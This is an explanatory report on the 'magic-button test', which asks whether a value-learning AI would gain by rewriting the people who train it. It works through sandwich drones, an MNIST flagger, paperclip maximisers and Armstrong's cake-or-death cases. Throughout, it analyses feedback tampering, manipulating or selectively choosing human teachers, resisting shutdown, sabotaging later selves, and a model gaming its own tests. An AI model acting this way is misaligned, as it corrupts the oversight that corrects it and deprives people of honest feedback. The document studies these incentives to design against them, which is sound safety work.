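# The magic-button test: would a value-learning AI gain by rewriting the people who teach it?

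## What the test asks

The magic-button test is a thought experiment about AI systems that learn their goals from people. A tester imagines giving such a system a button that rewrites human brains, then works out whether pressing it would leave the system better off by its own measure. If so, the design rewards the AI for corrupting its teachers.

Charlie Steiner proposed the test on 3 February 2016 in *Value learners & wireheading*, a short post on the discussion forum LessWrong. He posted it as Manfred, which his forum profile lists as his old username. He imagines an AI with "a magic button that could rewrite human brains" and asks whether pressing it would have "positive expected utility for it". If it would, he writes, the design has problems, even if the AI's only job is to flag pictures of handwritten nines. Little has been written about the test under its own name, but researchers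 have studied much the same incentive as "feedback tampering" and "value of control". They do not discuss Steiner's post, so the links this report draws between their work and the button are inferences.

### Agents that learn what to value

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number. The agent tries to maximise its expected utility, which is the average found by multiplying each outcome's number by its probability and adding the results. For example, a 60 per cent chance of an outcome worth 1 and a 40 per cent chance of one worth 0 have an expected utility of 0.6, so the agent prefers this gamble to a guaranteed outcome worth 0.5.

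Designers who cannot write down the right utility function can leave the agent uncertain about it. An agent that is uncertain which utility function is right, and that updates its view from what it observes, is a value learner. LessWrong's *Value Learning*, a reference page on the forum, traces the proposal to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*. Dewey's agent has a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule that assigns each of them a probability, given the agent's interaction history (everything it has done and observed). Simplified a little, the expected utility of an action *a* is

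EU(*a*) = Σ_h P(*h* | *a*) × Σ_U P(*U* | *h*) × *U*(*h*)

Here *h* is one possible complete history, P(*h* | *a*) is the probability that it occurs after action *a*, P(*U* | *h*) is the probability that *U* is the right utility function given that history, and *U*(*h*) is the history's score under *U*. The *h* in P(*U* | *h*) matters for the button because it means the agent scores each future using the view of its goals that it would hold in that future, rather than the view it holds now.

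Steiner shows why a value learner needs this with a drone that delivers a sandwich to a customer who is either at home or at work. The drone considers both equally likely, and it can find out which is right at the expense of a slightly lower score. Suppose a sandwich in the right place scores 1 and finding out subtracts 0.1. (These numbers are invented, as are those for the other drones below.) If the drone judges by its present, evenly divided utility function, either destination scores 0.5, and finding out first lowers that to 0.4. If it judges by the utility function it will have once it knows, finding out first scores 0.9, so only the forward-looking drone does it. But when a drone judges this way, a future can score well either because the task went well or because the utility function in force there is easy to satisfy.

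In Dewey's mathematics this need not lead to trouble. The updating rule is an abstract part of the agent's definition, which the agent cannot reach, so Steiner holds that value learning does not permit wireheading in the traditional sense. A working system, though, often gets its updates from people who answer questions, label examples or rate outputs. The update channel is the route by which their responses change the AI's utility function or reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, has such a channel. Developers fit a reward model to people's preferences among outputs, and the optimisation then relies on that model alone, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. Steiner worries about update channels because an agent's actions can influence people.

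### From the rat's lever to the people behind the signal

Wireheading means raising the measured score by interfering with what produces it instead of doing the task. The word goes back to rat experiments that Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999), the work began with a rat roaming an open field with an electrode in its brain, while the experimenter used a hand-held button to send quarter-second trains of current. Olds noticed that the rat kept going back to the spot where it had received the last shock. Tests followed in a Skinner box, a chamber in which the animal works the switch itself. The rats pressed a lever continually just for a brief pulse to the septal area, according to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner,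 1954*. Writers often add that rats pressed up to 5,000 times an hour, some for 24 hours without rest. A Macmillan textbook caption, *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, attributes those figures to a 1956 article by Olds.

A machine with a reward signal could behave much like the rats. A reinforcement learning agent chooses actions to maximize a numerical reward. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) describes a cleaning agent that earns more reward the less dirt it observes. If the reward is stored in the agent's memory, and the agent can inspect and modify itself, it may find that address and write in the highest value. The paper also reports simulations in small grid worlds where an agent could collect reward from dispensers or step on a special tile. In one version, the tile replaced the reward signal with the largest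 feasible number, about 10^16. Agents with limited computing power sometimes failed to use the tile, but they used it consistently when their planning horizon was long enough.

The comparison with the rat is less exact for agents that have no reward signal to seize. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) discusses the delusion box, an imagined device through which an agent raises the reward it observes. He calls it a precise analogy to the rat's bar for a reinforcement learner, and says there is no analogy as precise for other agents. A value learner has a utility function and a source of updates to it, so if anything corresponds to the rat's wire, it is an attack on that source.

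*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "feedback tampering" for cases where an agent influences how people or data train its reward function. In one hypothetical case, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to send itself an update that keeps its reward at the maximum. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists the register that holds the reward, the reward model's code, the observations the model reads, and the human feedback that trains it as possible targets for tampering. An agent can tamper with the feedback by influencing the people who give it, even without access to its own hardware.

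An AI could change people's preferences through ordinary interaction, without surgery. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) gives the example of an assistant that is rewarded in training for total user satisfaction and may steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. *REALab* (2020), a framework for simulating tampering, is based on the premise that agents can influence any feedback mechanism, so users may come to approve of actions they would at first have rejected. Both cases are hypothetical, and in the first it is unclear how anyone would determine whether the assistant had influenced its users' preferences. Steiner's button removes the slow persuasion and the doubt over whether it happened, leaving only the question of whether the AI would gain from the change.

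### Willingness to pay

Read literally, "positive expected utility" is not quite the right condition. An agent may expect a positive score if it presses the button and a higher one if it does not, and then it has no motive to press. The question has to be comparative. Write

willingness to pay = EU(press) − EU(no press)

where each term assumes that the agent goes on to act as well as it can. The name is apt because the difference is a price. If pressing costs the agent *c* units of utility, it presses when EU(press) − *c* is greater than EU(no press), and so it will accept any cost below the difference. Both terms come from the agent's own decision rule. A designer's horror at the result does not enter the sum, and neither do the wishes of the people in question, except so far as the design counts them.

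Three sandwich drones show the possible signs of the gain from pressing the button. A flight to the customer's workplace always succeeds, while a flight to the customer's home succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The customer is equally likely to be in either place and, left alone, answers truthfully when asked where to deliver. The button makes the customer answer "work" in either place.

| Drone | EU(press) | EU(no press) | Willingness to pay |
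|---|---|---|---|
| Order-taking: the right place is whatever the customer answers | 1.0 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| Customer-finding: the right place is where the customer is | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Fixed-address: an earlier answer, "home", settles the matter | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Without the button, the order-taking drone expects an easy flight half the time and a risky one half the time, which averages 0.8. With the button it always gets the easy flight, so it would give something up to have the button pressed, and it fails the test. The customer-finding drone treats the answer only as evidence, which the button destroys. The best it can do afterwards is fly to the workplace and be right half the time, so it would give up as much as 0.3 to stop somebody else from pressing the button. The fixed-address drone takes no further answers, so it is indifferent to the button.

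All three fit the formula for a value learner, but they differ in P(*U* | *h*). Because the history *h* includes the agent's own actions, a designer can write an updating rule that ignores any answer given after a button press, or one that takes every answer at face value.

Two value learners that behave identically in daily use can also get opposite results on the test, because adding a constant to only one candidate utility function can change the result. Adding 10 to every candidate function changes nothing, since the tens cancel in the subtraction. Adding 10 to the "home" function alone doesn't change the order-taking drone's ordinary deliveries, because the bonus is the same wherever it flies once the customer has answered. But the drone now expects 5.8 without the button and still 1.0 with it, so its willingness to pay falls from +0.2 to −4.8.

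### Why the button is magic

No sandwich drone can rewrite a brain, and a test limited to what systems can do today would pass most of them because they are weak. The problem appears on a small scale in Majha and colleagues' simulations, where some agents left the tile alone only because they had not planned far enough ahead to discover it. Steiner's button gives the system the ability, so the tester can examine its motive alone. Motive matters in practice because, as Everitt and colleagues argue, a design that gives an agent no reason to tamper stays safe from reward tampering however capable the agent becomes.

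The test's closest formal relative also imagines magical control. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) consider a lecturer who cares about students' test results and must decide whether to put a lecture online. They ask whether the lecturer would want to control a given variable by magic. The lecturer would want to control student illness, because it keeps students from class, even though the decision about the lecture doesn't affect it. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) calls this the value of control and defines it by whether the agent can benefit from setting a variable's value. Under the exact definition in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), a variable has positive value of control if the agent's maximum expected utility is higher when it also chooses how that variable behaves.

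They distinguish this from whether the agent can control the variable. Their example is a system that recommends posts and is scored on clicks. The opinions users held before they saw any posts have positive value of control, but no recommendation can change them. The opinions users form afterwards are also useful to control, and the system can influence them. It might, for example, choose posts that stir strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

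The test overstates the incentives that shape an agent's behavior because it includes gains the agent has no means of obtaining. Carey and colleagues give the example of a chess program, which would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring that about. In the same way, the test counts what an AI would gain from pressing a button it will never have.

### What a tester has to fix first

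Steiner doesn't specify what the button writes into people, who chooses the setting, or whether the rewritten people still send updates. Each of these points can change the answer, and the discussion of them here is this report's own analysis, built on his question.

The same design can gain or lose depending on what the rewriting makes people say. The order-taking drone gains 0.2 from a button that makes the customer answer "work" and loses 0.2 from one that makes the customer answer "home". A drone can also gain from a rewriting that doesn't corrupt the customer. Suppose that the customer, left alone, gives the wrong place one time in ten. The customer-finding drone then expects 0.72, and a button that cured the mistakes would raise this to 0.8, but only because the drone would have better information. A tester looking for corruption therefore has to specify a button that makes the answers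 more convenient without making them more accurate.

The result also depends on who chooses the button's setting. If a coin toss decides between "work" and "home", the order-taking drone's gains and losses cancel and it looks indifferent. If the drone decides, it picks "work" and fails the test. Everitt and Carey's group define value of control so that the agent always chooses, and it can never be negative because the agent can choose to leave people as they are. A test based on this definition can show whether an agent has a motive to press the button, but detecting an agent that would accept a loss to protect its teachers requires a button with a fixed setting.

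Last, the result depends on whether the rewritten people go on teaching. Suppose pressing the button silences the customer, and the order-taking drone, receiving no answer, falls back on even odds. It then expects 0.5 and would give up 0.3 to avoid a press, although it would give up 0.2 for a button that only changed the answer. People can also affect the drone's success in ways other than sending updates. The fixed-address drone, which ignores all new answers, would still give up to 0.4 for a button that made the customer clear a landing pad at home so that every flight there succeeded. This gain comes from the customer's help rather than from a change in the drone's instructions, so a tester who wants to examine the update channel must hold the rest of people's conduct fixed.

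## The original case: an AI that flags handwritten nines

Before introducing the button, Steiner discusses two machines with simple tasks, the sandwich drone and a program that picks out handwritten nines. The program shows how an agent can gain from rewriting its teachers if it judges its actions by its later utility function, as the drone must.

### Why the drone has to look ahead

The drone will give up 0.1 utility to ask where the customer is only if it evaluates asking with the utility function it will have after the answer. Its current function scores both addresses 0.5, so no answer can help it choose between them. After the answer, one address scores 1 and the other scores 0.

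The contrast also holds when the odds are uneven. A drone that is 70 per cent sure of "home" expects 0.7 from flying there at once. Asking still yields 0.9 by its later function, so the drone asks whenever it is less than 90 per cent sure. But asking yields 0.1 less than not asking by its present function, however unsure the drone is.

Steiner admits that value learning is a roundabout way to deliver a sandwich. A designer could treat the address as an ordinary unknown fact and give the drone the fixed goal of taking the sandwich to wherever the customer is. Value learning is useful when nobody can say in advance which fact would determine the goal.

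*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes how each way of judging affects an agent that can edit its own utility function. In one example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that returns 1 in every situation. If the agent judges by its later function, no chess move can score higher than typing the command. If it judges by its current function and foresees the effect of the edit, it leaves the function alone, because a player satisfied with any position would win fewer games.

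The second design has the drone's problem, even though it looks safer. Everitt and colleagues point out that a value learner of this kind would have an incentive to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. A designer who wants the learning to continue therefore has a reason to let the agent judge by its later function, but then the agent has a reason to make that function easy to satisfy. Their agents edit themselves directly, so extending the result to a button that edits people is an inference, though the gain arises in the same way.

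### The flagger and its changing score

The program is meant to flag all the 9s in MNIST, a standard collection of scanned handwritten digits. A neural network takes an image and a decision to flag it or not, and returns a number between −1 and 1. At each time step, a fixed procedure trains the network on all previous examples, aiming for 1 on correct flaggings and −1 on mistakes. People judge which are which. The update channel runs from their verdicts, through the training, to the number that the program tries to raise.

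The network scores a single decision at a single time step, and the designer still has to choose how the program uses those scores. Steiner's simplest design is the greedy agent, which takes whatever decision scores highest now. Rewriting people would change only later networks, whose scores the greedy agent doesn't count. It would therefore give up none of its present score to press the button, unless the current network itself gives pressing a high score. This is a weak form of safety, since the agent would press if doing so also raised its present score by 0.01. The greedy agent also does no planning, so all the intelligence has to come from the network, and Steiner doubts that this would work in messy environments.

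*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent training method that gives short-sighted agents some foresight. It rewards each step for its immediate result plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The agent never optimises for what actually happens afterwards. In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made the second step trivial. Under MONA, it earned less of the measured reward but did much better on high-quality tests the researchers had held back.

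Whether a MONA agent would press the button seems to depend on when the rewriting takes effect. If it takes effect after the overseer has rated the press, the agent gains nothing, because higher approval at later steps doesn't benefit it. If it takes effect sooner, the rewritten overseer rates the press, and the agent gains. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever is approving its current action. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) likewise warns that an agent with a short horizon can stumble into a hack that is rewarded immediately.

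### What the button is worth to a planner

A more capable flagger scores each action by the utility function it expects to have at some future time step. Steiner proposes the button for this design. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 images remain and that people will approve 90 per cent of the flagger's decisions. Suppose also that the network it expects to have agrees exactly with people's verdicts, and that the button makes people approve everything.

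EU(no press) = 900 × 1 + 100 × (−1) = 800

EU(press) = 1,000 × 1 = 1,000

Willingness to pay = 1,000 − 800 = 200

The flagger could leave 199 images unjudged while it arranged the button press, scoring 0 on each, and still finish with 801. The press raises the score for each of the 100 rejected decisions from −1 to 1, but those decisions are still wrong, so the flagger gains without finding any more nines. Accuracy would probably fall, because a careful decision would now score no better than a random one.

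The figure of 200 ignores the honest verdicts from before the press, which still affect the scores because the network trains on *all* previous examples. As a crude model, let the score for a mistake be the average of all past verdicts on mistakes of that kind. When honest and rewritten verdicts are equal in number, a mistake scores 0, the 1,000 images yield 900 points, and the flagger would give up at most 100 points to press the button. With nine honest verdicts for every rewritten one, a mistake scores −0.8 and the flagger would give up at most 20. The honest verdicts make the button less valuable, but the flagger still fails the test, and it has a reason to press early, before more of them accumulate.

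### Short horizons and self-sabotage

Whether pressing the button is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the flagger looks. In the simple version, each later image adds an average of 0.2 points to the value of pressing, so if pressing loses 10 points, it is worthwhile only when the flagger counts more than 50 later images. Shortening the horizon might therefore seem an easy way to pass the test. Dewey's rule requires examining every possible future to its end, which practical planners can't do, so they need some such limit anyway. Go programs, for example, look a moderate number of moves ahead and then estimate how good the resulting position is.

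Steiner warns that a limited horizon gives an agent a motive to tamper with its later self. Suppose the flagger always counts the next 100 images. At image 1 it counts images 1 to 100, but at image 2 it will count images 2 to 101, and it may then give up points on image 50 to gain more on image 101. Judged at image 1, this trade is a pure loss, because image 101 doesn't count yet. The flagger can prevent it by editing itself to look 99 images ahead at the next step, then 98, and so on, which keeps the end point at image 100. Steiner calls approximations like this limited horizon "sticky", because an agent that uses one sees any change in it over time as undesirable value drift.

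A comment on *Value learners & wireheading* gives a human version. A hedonist who cares only about the next three years takes out a loan due at the end of that period and plans to spend it all on pleasure. But in two years he will care about the repayment and start to worry, which will spoil the third year. By his present standards, the best plan includes a way to stop his later self from worrying.

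The mathematics behind this predates the post. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) show that an agent with a constant look-ahead is time-inconsistent, meaning it may abandon its own plans just because time has passed. An agent with a fixed end date avoids this problem, but its designer must know its lifetime beforehand. Their example is an agent that counts only rewards from the present step and the next. It can collect a reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 if it waits one step, 3/4 if it waits two, and so on. Waiting one more step always looks better, so the agent waits forever and collects nothing.

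An agent that foresees its own inconsistency can try to prevent it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) uses "sophisticated" for such an agent and "naive" for one that wrongly expects to keep to its plans. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019), Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that a powerful AI might rewrite its preferences so that its later selves keep its present priorities. If it couldn't, it might make its later self less intelligent or corrupt the information that self receives. Steiner imagines a milder case in which a Go program that can't edit itself makes weaker moves to limit the options its later self could misjudge.

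There is little evidence that agents do this in practice, and Steiner predicts it only for "sufficiently clever and self-aware agents". Lattimore and Hutter say serious inconsistency seems rare in game-playing programs, presumably because few strategic games reward delay the way their example does. Inconsistent planning may still lower scores. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) reports that a time-consistent agent outscored a time-inconsistent one in 33 of 50 Atari games, though this result doesn't show whether agents sabotage their later selves. Still, a designer who shortens the horizon to make the button worthless may give a capable agent a different reason to interfere with its own updates.

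### When pressing the button is not wireheading

Flagging nines makes the test easier to interpret because people's preferences have almost no bearing on whether a scribble is a 9. Making people easier to please therefore cannot improve the result, and the tester can count the correct decisions before and after the button press and see that only approval has risen. An AI that advises on school policy would be a harder case, because a change in parents' opinions might be part of success, and the tester would have to argue about whether the change was good. Flagging nines is also an unambitious goal, so ambition can't explain a positive answer.

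An AI with a dull goal can still have other motives. Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources unless special precautions were taken. The flagger earns nothing on images it never sees, so it would also lose out if its operators shut it down.

The paperclip maximiser, a stock example of an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, has only this kind of motive. Its utility function is fixed, and it doesn't learn from people. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that people will close its factory before it makes any paperclips, and that it will otherwise make 1,000. Without the button, the maximiser expects 600 paperclips. If the button makes people cooperative, it expects 1,000, so it would give up as many as 400 paperclips to press it. It fails the test even though it has no update channel to corrupt,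 so a positive answer alone does not prove wireheading.

Many other goals could produce the same result. Instrumental convergence is the idea that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining power, are useful for a wide range of final goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) applies a version of this idea to human override, which it treats as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal. It also concedes that the direction of an incentive, without its size, is not enough to predict behaviour. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises the related objection that, even if power would help an agent achieve its goal, a further argument is needed to show that the agent will pursue power.

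That objection has less force against the magic-button test, which concerns only how much the AI would gain by pressing the button. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but expects it to have limited predictive use, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A button that rewrites human brains comes close to offering that, so testers should expect to find that even AIs that learn nothing from people would gain by pressing it.

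### Cutting the update channel

Steiner doesn't offer a way to tell the two motives apart. One could extend his test by repeating the calculation with the update channel cut. Pressing the button still changes people, and they still treat the AI differently, but the AI's utility function receives the updates it would have received if nobody had pressed it.

With the channel cut, the flagger expects 800 points whether or not it presses the button, so the most it would give up to press falls from 200 points to 0. Its whole gain therefore came through the channel. The paperclip maximiser has no such channel and would still give up as many as 400 points to press, because its gain is ordinary instrumental gain.

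An AI can have both motives at once. Suppose the flagger's operators have a 25 per cent chance of retiring it before the first image, and that pressing the button would also prevent this.

| Verdicts that reach the flagger | EU(press) | EU(no press) | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever people actually say | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Honest verdicts, press or no press | 800 | 600 | 200 |
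| Approval of everything, press or no press | 1,000 | 750 | 250 |

The second row is the control. Cutting the channel reduces the 400 points to 200, which the flagger gains by staying in operation.

The third row adapts a method from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024). To test whether an agent intends an outcome, they guarantee it under a different action and check whether the agent would still prefer the original action. Their example is a coffee-fetching robot that resists attempts to switch it off. If something else guaranteed that it would stay on, the robot could stop resisting, so staying on was part of what it intended. Guaranteeing approval without a press leaves the flagger a gain of 250 instead of 200. The figures differ because universal approval is worth 200 points to a flagger certain to keep running and only 150 to one that may be retired.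 Either way, part of the gain is unrelated to the update channel.

The tester should compare these amounts, because the decision whether to press can mislead. If the flagger lost 300 points by pressing, it would press under the conditions in the first row and refuse under those in the second. Someone who saw only the decisions might conclude that the update channel was the whole motive, although staying in operation was worth 200 points by itself. Ward and colleagues describe a similar case. Alice gives to charity to help people, look good and get a tax deduction, and she would keep her money if she received only one of these benefits.

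The cut also has to be narrow. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a training method that ignores any benefit an action brings by changing a chosen part of the world, such as users' preferences. It calculates benefits as if that part had the values it would have had under a default action. The paper proves that this removes the agent's incentive to control that part, although the agent may still change it as a side effect. A tester who applied the method to everything about people would also erase the paperclip maximiser's 400 and mistake the maximiser for a wireheader. The control should hold only the updates fixed and still count the change in people's cooperation. Steiner's remedy, a model that omits the AI's influence on its updates, would build this narrow cut into the design.

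The test is harder to run on a real system, because nobody can read off its expected utilities. Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural version, in which the tester fixes an outcome and checks whether the system acts differently. They told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana", and it stopped hinting once the user had said the word. In another trial, GPT-4 translated a French text on making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. By this test, the refusal implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him, but the extra sentence more likely drew attention to the danger. A tester who tells a model that its ratings no longer count could misread its intentions in the same way, because the announcement might change its behaviour for some other reason.

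## Cake or death: when an AI can choose what it learns

The flagger gains from the button because its training counts every verdict, including those it produced by rewriting people. A different updating rule could exclude those verdicts. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, looked for rules that give an agent no reason to steer its own learning. He tested them on an imaginary agent that is unsure whether it should bake someone a cake or kill them. His example has no magic button, so the calculations here that include one are not his.

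### The term that the designer writes

In the notation of Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Dewey's value learner picks the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ_w P(*w* | *e*, *a*) × Σ_u P(C(*u*) | *w*) × *u*(*w*)

The structure is the same as for the value learners described earlier, except that a possible world *w* replaces the complete history. A world includes what the agent will do and hear, and *e* is the evidence so far. C(*u*) means that the utility function *u* is correct, so P(C(*u*) | *w*) is the probability that *u* is correct in world *w*.

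Events can prove the forecast P(*w* | *e*, *a*) wrong, but not P(C(*u*) | *w*), which the designer sets, because a "moral fact" in Armstrong's sense is only a fact that the agent's programming treats as relevant to its values. Suppose the agent presses the button and a rewritten person says "death is moral". The designer may have set the probability that death is correct in that world to 1, or left it at 0.5. If it is 1, the agent's rule requires it to count the answer, even though the agent knows it got that answer by rewriting the person's brain.

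According to *Value learners & wireheading*, Dewey held that an agent can't deliberately raise the probability of one utility function so long as the distribution over them is well behaved. Steiner thinks this helps only if the designers understand and trust the overall function the agent ends up maximising. If they start from a present utility function and add rules for updating it, the system may develop in surprising directions, some of them close to wireheading. Much depends on what "well behaved" requires, which the cake-or-death cases help to clarify.

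### A free question that the agent avoids

Armstrong borrowed the choice from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It has two candidate utility functions and gives each a probability of 0.5. One assigns 1 to each cake and 0 to each death, and the other assigns 1 to each death and 0 to each cake. Before acting, the agent can ask which function is right without giving anything up, and it will accept the answer completely. It considers the answers "cake" and "death" equally likely.

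The naive problem, as he calls it, comes from a small error in the equation. The designer writes P(C(*u*) | *e*, *a*) instead of P(C(*u*) | *w*), so the probability depends on the evidence so far and the action but not on the world. Since the agent doesn't know what it will hear, this probability is 0.5 for both candidates, even in worlds where it has heard the answer. If the answer is "cake", it will bake a cake, which it now scores at 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the answer is "death", it will cause three deaths, which it now scores at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

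EU(ask) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1

EU(don't ask) = 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

So it doesn't ask, and it kills three people.

The sandwich drone had the same fault when it judged by its present utility function, but it only declined to give anything up for an answer. This agent turns down a free answer and would give up as much as 0.5 utility to avoid hearing it, because "cake" would lead its later self to do something it now rates poorly. Armstrong warns that this mistake is easy to make without noticing. He sees some of it in Dewey's paper, which he says doesn't distinguish between worlds that the agent can't tell apart.

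Restoring P(C(*u*) | *w*) fixes the naive problem. *Cake, or death!*, Armstrong's earlier forum post on the case, gives the corrected calculation. A cake baked after the answer "cake" scores the full 1, and three deaths after the answer "death" score the full 3. The agent therefore asks, because asking is worth 2 on average and acting without asking is worth at most 1.5.

### When the agent knows what it will hear

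Now suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, the result is one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split because nobody has told it the answer, and three deaths are worth 1.5, so it again chooses not to ask.

This is the sophisticated problem, and the corrected equation doesn't prevent it. The agent judges each world by the values it would hold there, as the designer intended. The designer chose the wrong P(C(*u*) | *w*), so the agent's values change when it hears an answer, but not when it only knows what the answer would be. A reply under Armstrong's *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* compares this to a child who knows their mother would forbid a cookie but takes it without asking, because they don't consider it wrong until she has said so.

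The agent avoids or seeks an answer depending on which option is easier. If it could make three cakes or one death, and it expected to hear "cake", asking would be worth 3, compared with 1.5 for acting without asking. Armstrong expects such an agent to scheme for the answer and give up some utility to get it.

When people disagree, the agent can choose whom to ask. *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility* describes 100 people called Happy Harry, who all say "cake", and one Gory Gertrude, who says "death". If the agent can again cause three deaths or bake one cake, hearing from Gertrude is worth 3, hearing from a Harry is worth 1, and hearing from nobody is worth 1.5. The agent would therefore ignore the hundred Harrys and give up as much as 1.5 to hear from Gertrude.

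An agent could also use subtler methods, such as asking its questions when people are tired or wording them ambiguously. It could exploit the trolley problem, in which people react differently to diverting a train so that it kills one person and to pushing someone in front of it, although the two cases are formally similar. An agent that is supposed to generalise from simple examples could choose whichever example leads to the rule it wants. Armstrong lists these methods along with bribes, threats and taking over the communication channel. The magic button achieves the same result with no risk of failure.

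A commenter on *Cake, or death!* traces the sophisticated problem to the meaning of "world". If a world contains only what actually happens, an agent that never asks lives in a world without an answer. But a world could also include what the programmer would say if asked. An agent that knows what the programmer would say then already knows which world it is in, and it gains nothing by not asking.

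### Adding the button

Suppose pressing the button makes people say "death is moral". The agent uses the corrected equation, can again make one cake or cause three deaths, and doesn't know what honest people would say. How much it gains by pressing the button depends on whether its rule counts a rewritten answer and whether it could have asked an honest person instead.

| Does a rewritten answer count? | Can the agent get an honest answer? | EU(press) | EU(no press) | Willingness to pay |
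|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, fully | No | 3 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Yes, fully | Yes, free | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| No | No | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| No | Yes, free, unless it presses first | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 |

An agent that counts rewritten people's answers and has nobody to ask beforehand would give up as much as 1.5 to press the button. If it could get an honest answer without giving anything up, it would give up at most 1 to press, because honest people might say "death" without being rewritten. If rewritten people's answers don't count, pressing the button can only destroy a source of honest answers, and the agent would give up as much as 0.5 to protect that source.

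A rule that only gives rewritten answers less weight still fails the test. Suppose hearing "death is moral" from a rewritten person raises the probability that death is correct from 0.5 to *p*. Three deaths then score 3*p*, so an agent with no honest person to ask gains 3*p* − 1.5 by rewriting someone. At *p* = 0.6 the gain is 0.3. The gain is zero only if the answer leaves the probability at 0.5.

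The naive agent can also fail. It would rather not ask, but people may volunteer their views. If it knows they will, its expected utility is 1 without the button and 1.5 with it, so it would sacrifice up to 0.5 to ensure that nobody says "cake".

### Conservation of expected ethics

To stop the agent steering its values, Armstrong borrows a rule from probability theory. People who are waiting for a piece of evidence can't expect it to make them more confident in a hypothesis, because if they did, they should already be more confident. Someone who is 50 per cent sure may end up at 100 per cent or at 0, but has to consider these equally likely. This is known as conservation of expected evidence. For a hypothesis *g* and an observation *o* that may or may not occur,

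P(*g*) = P(*g* | *o*) × P(*o*) + P(*g* | not *o*) × P(not *o*)

Armstrong requires the same of values and calls the result "conservation of expected ethics". For every utility function *u* and every action *a*,

E[P(C(*u*) | *a*)] = P(C(*u*))

The left side is the probability the agent expects to assign to *u* after taking action *a*. The action may change that probability a lot, but the agent can't predict the direction.

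The sophisticated problem then disappears. If the agent knows that people would say "cake", it expects to value only cake after asking, so it has to value only cake already. Three deaths score 0 whether or not it asks. The condition also handles a button that makes everyone say "death". If an agent gives death a probability of 0.5 and knows what the rewritten people will say, their answer must leave that probability at 0.5.

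The condition fails for a statement that mixes values with ordinary facts. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other. It doesn't yet know which is easy and which is hard, but it will find out before it acts. Left alone, it will make three of the easy thing, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source is about to tell it "the moral value is the hard one", it will instead make one of the hard thing and score 1. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.5 to avoid the source. If the source were about to say that the *easy* one was moral, listening would be worth 3, and the agent would have a strong incentive to ask.

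Cake and death each have a probability of 0.5 before the agent hears the statement and immediately afterwards. The agent can therefore obey conservation of expected ethics and still have a motive to choose what it learns.

Commenters on *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, which contains an earlier version of the problem, objected that the agent had merely received bad news. People who learn that a plan will yield 0.1 when they had hoped for 1 may be disappointed, but they have no reason to stop anyone telling them, because the plan would have yielded 0.1 anyway. In standard decision theory, free information about the world never lowers a maximiser's expected utility. The reply in the thread was that value-updating agents are different, because conservation of expected evidence is not guaranteed for mixed statements unless the designer builds it in. The cake-or-death agent does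 score better if it avoids the source, since its rule then keeps giving it half credit for producing three of the easier item. One objector thought the agent should not work this way, and that if an AI confidently predicts someone will call its action bad, the prediction should already count as evidence that the action is bad.

Armstrong's stronger condition has this effect. It applies conservation of expected ethics given any fact *h*:

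E[P(C(*u*) | *h*, *a*)] = P(C(*u*) | *h*)

Suppose *h* is "death is easy". An agent that listened to the source would then give death a probability of 0. Under the stronger condition, an agent that doesn't listen but knows what the source would say must also give death a probability of 0, given that death is easy. The same is true of cake if cake is easy. Either way, the agent makes one of the hard thing and scores 1, so it gains nothing by not listening.

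Armstrong writes that the equation and the stronger condition together "seem sufficient" to prevent this kind of manipulation, but he doesn't prove it. In his earlier post he admitted that the weaker condition had also felt sufficient, so his intuition was probably unreliable. He didn't know how to build an agent that satisfies the stronger condition, and he suspected the condition might be too strong to be useful unless designers limited the facts it covers. The 2015 paper then turns to a different design, an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values.

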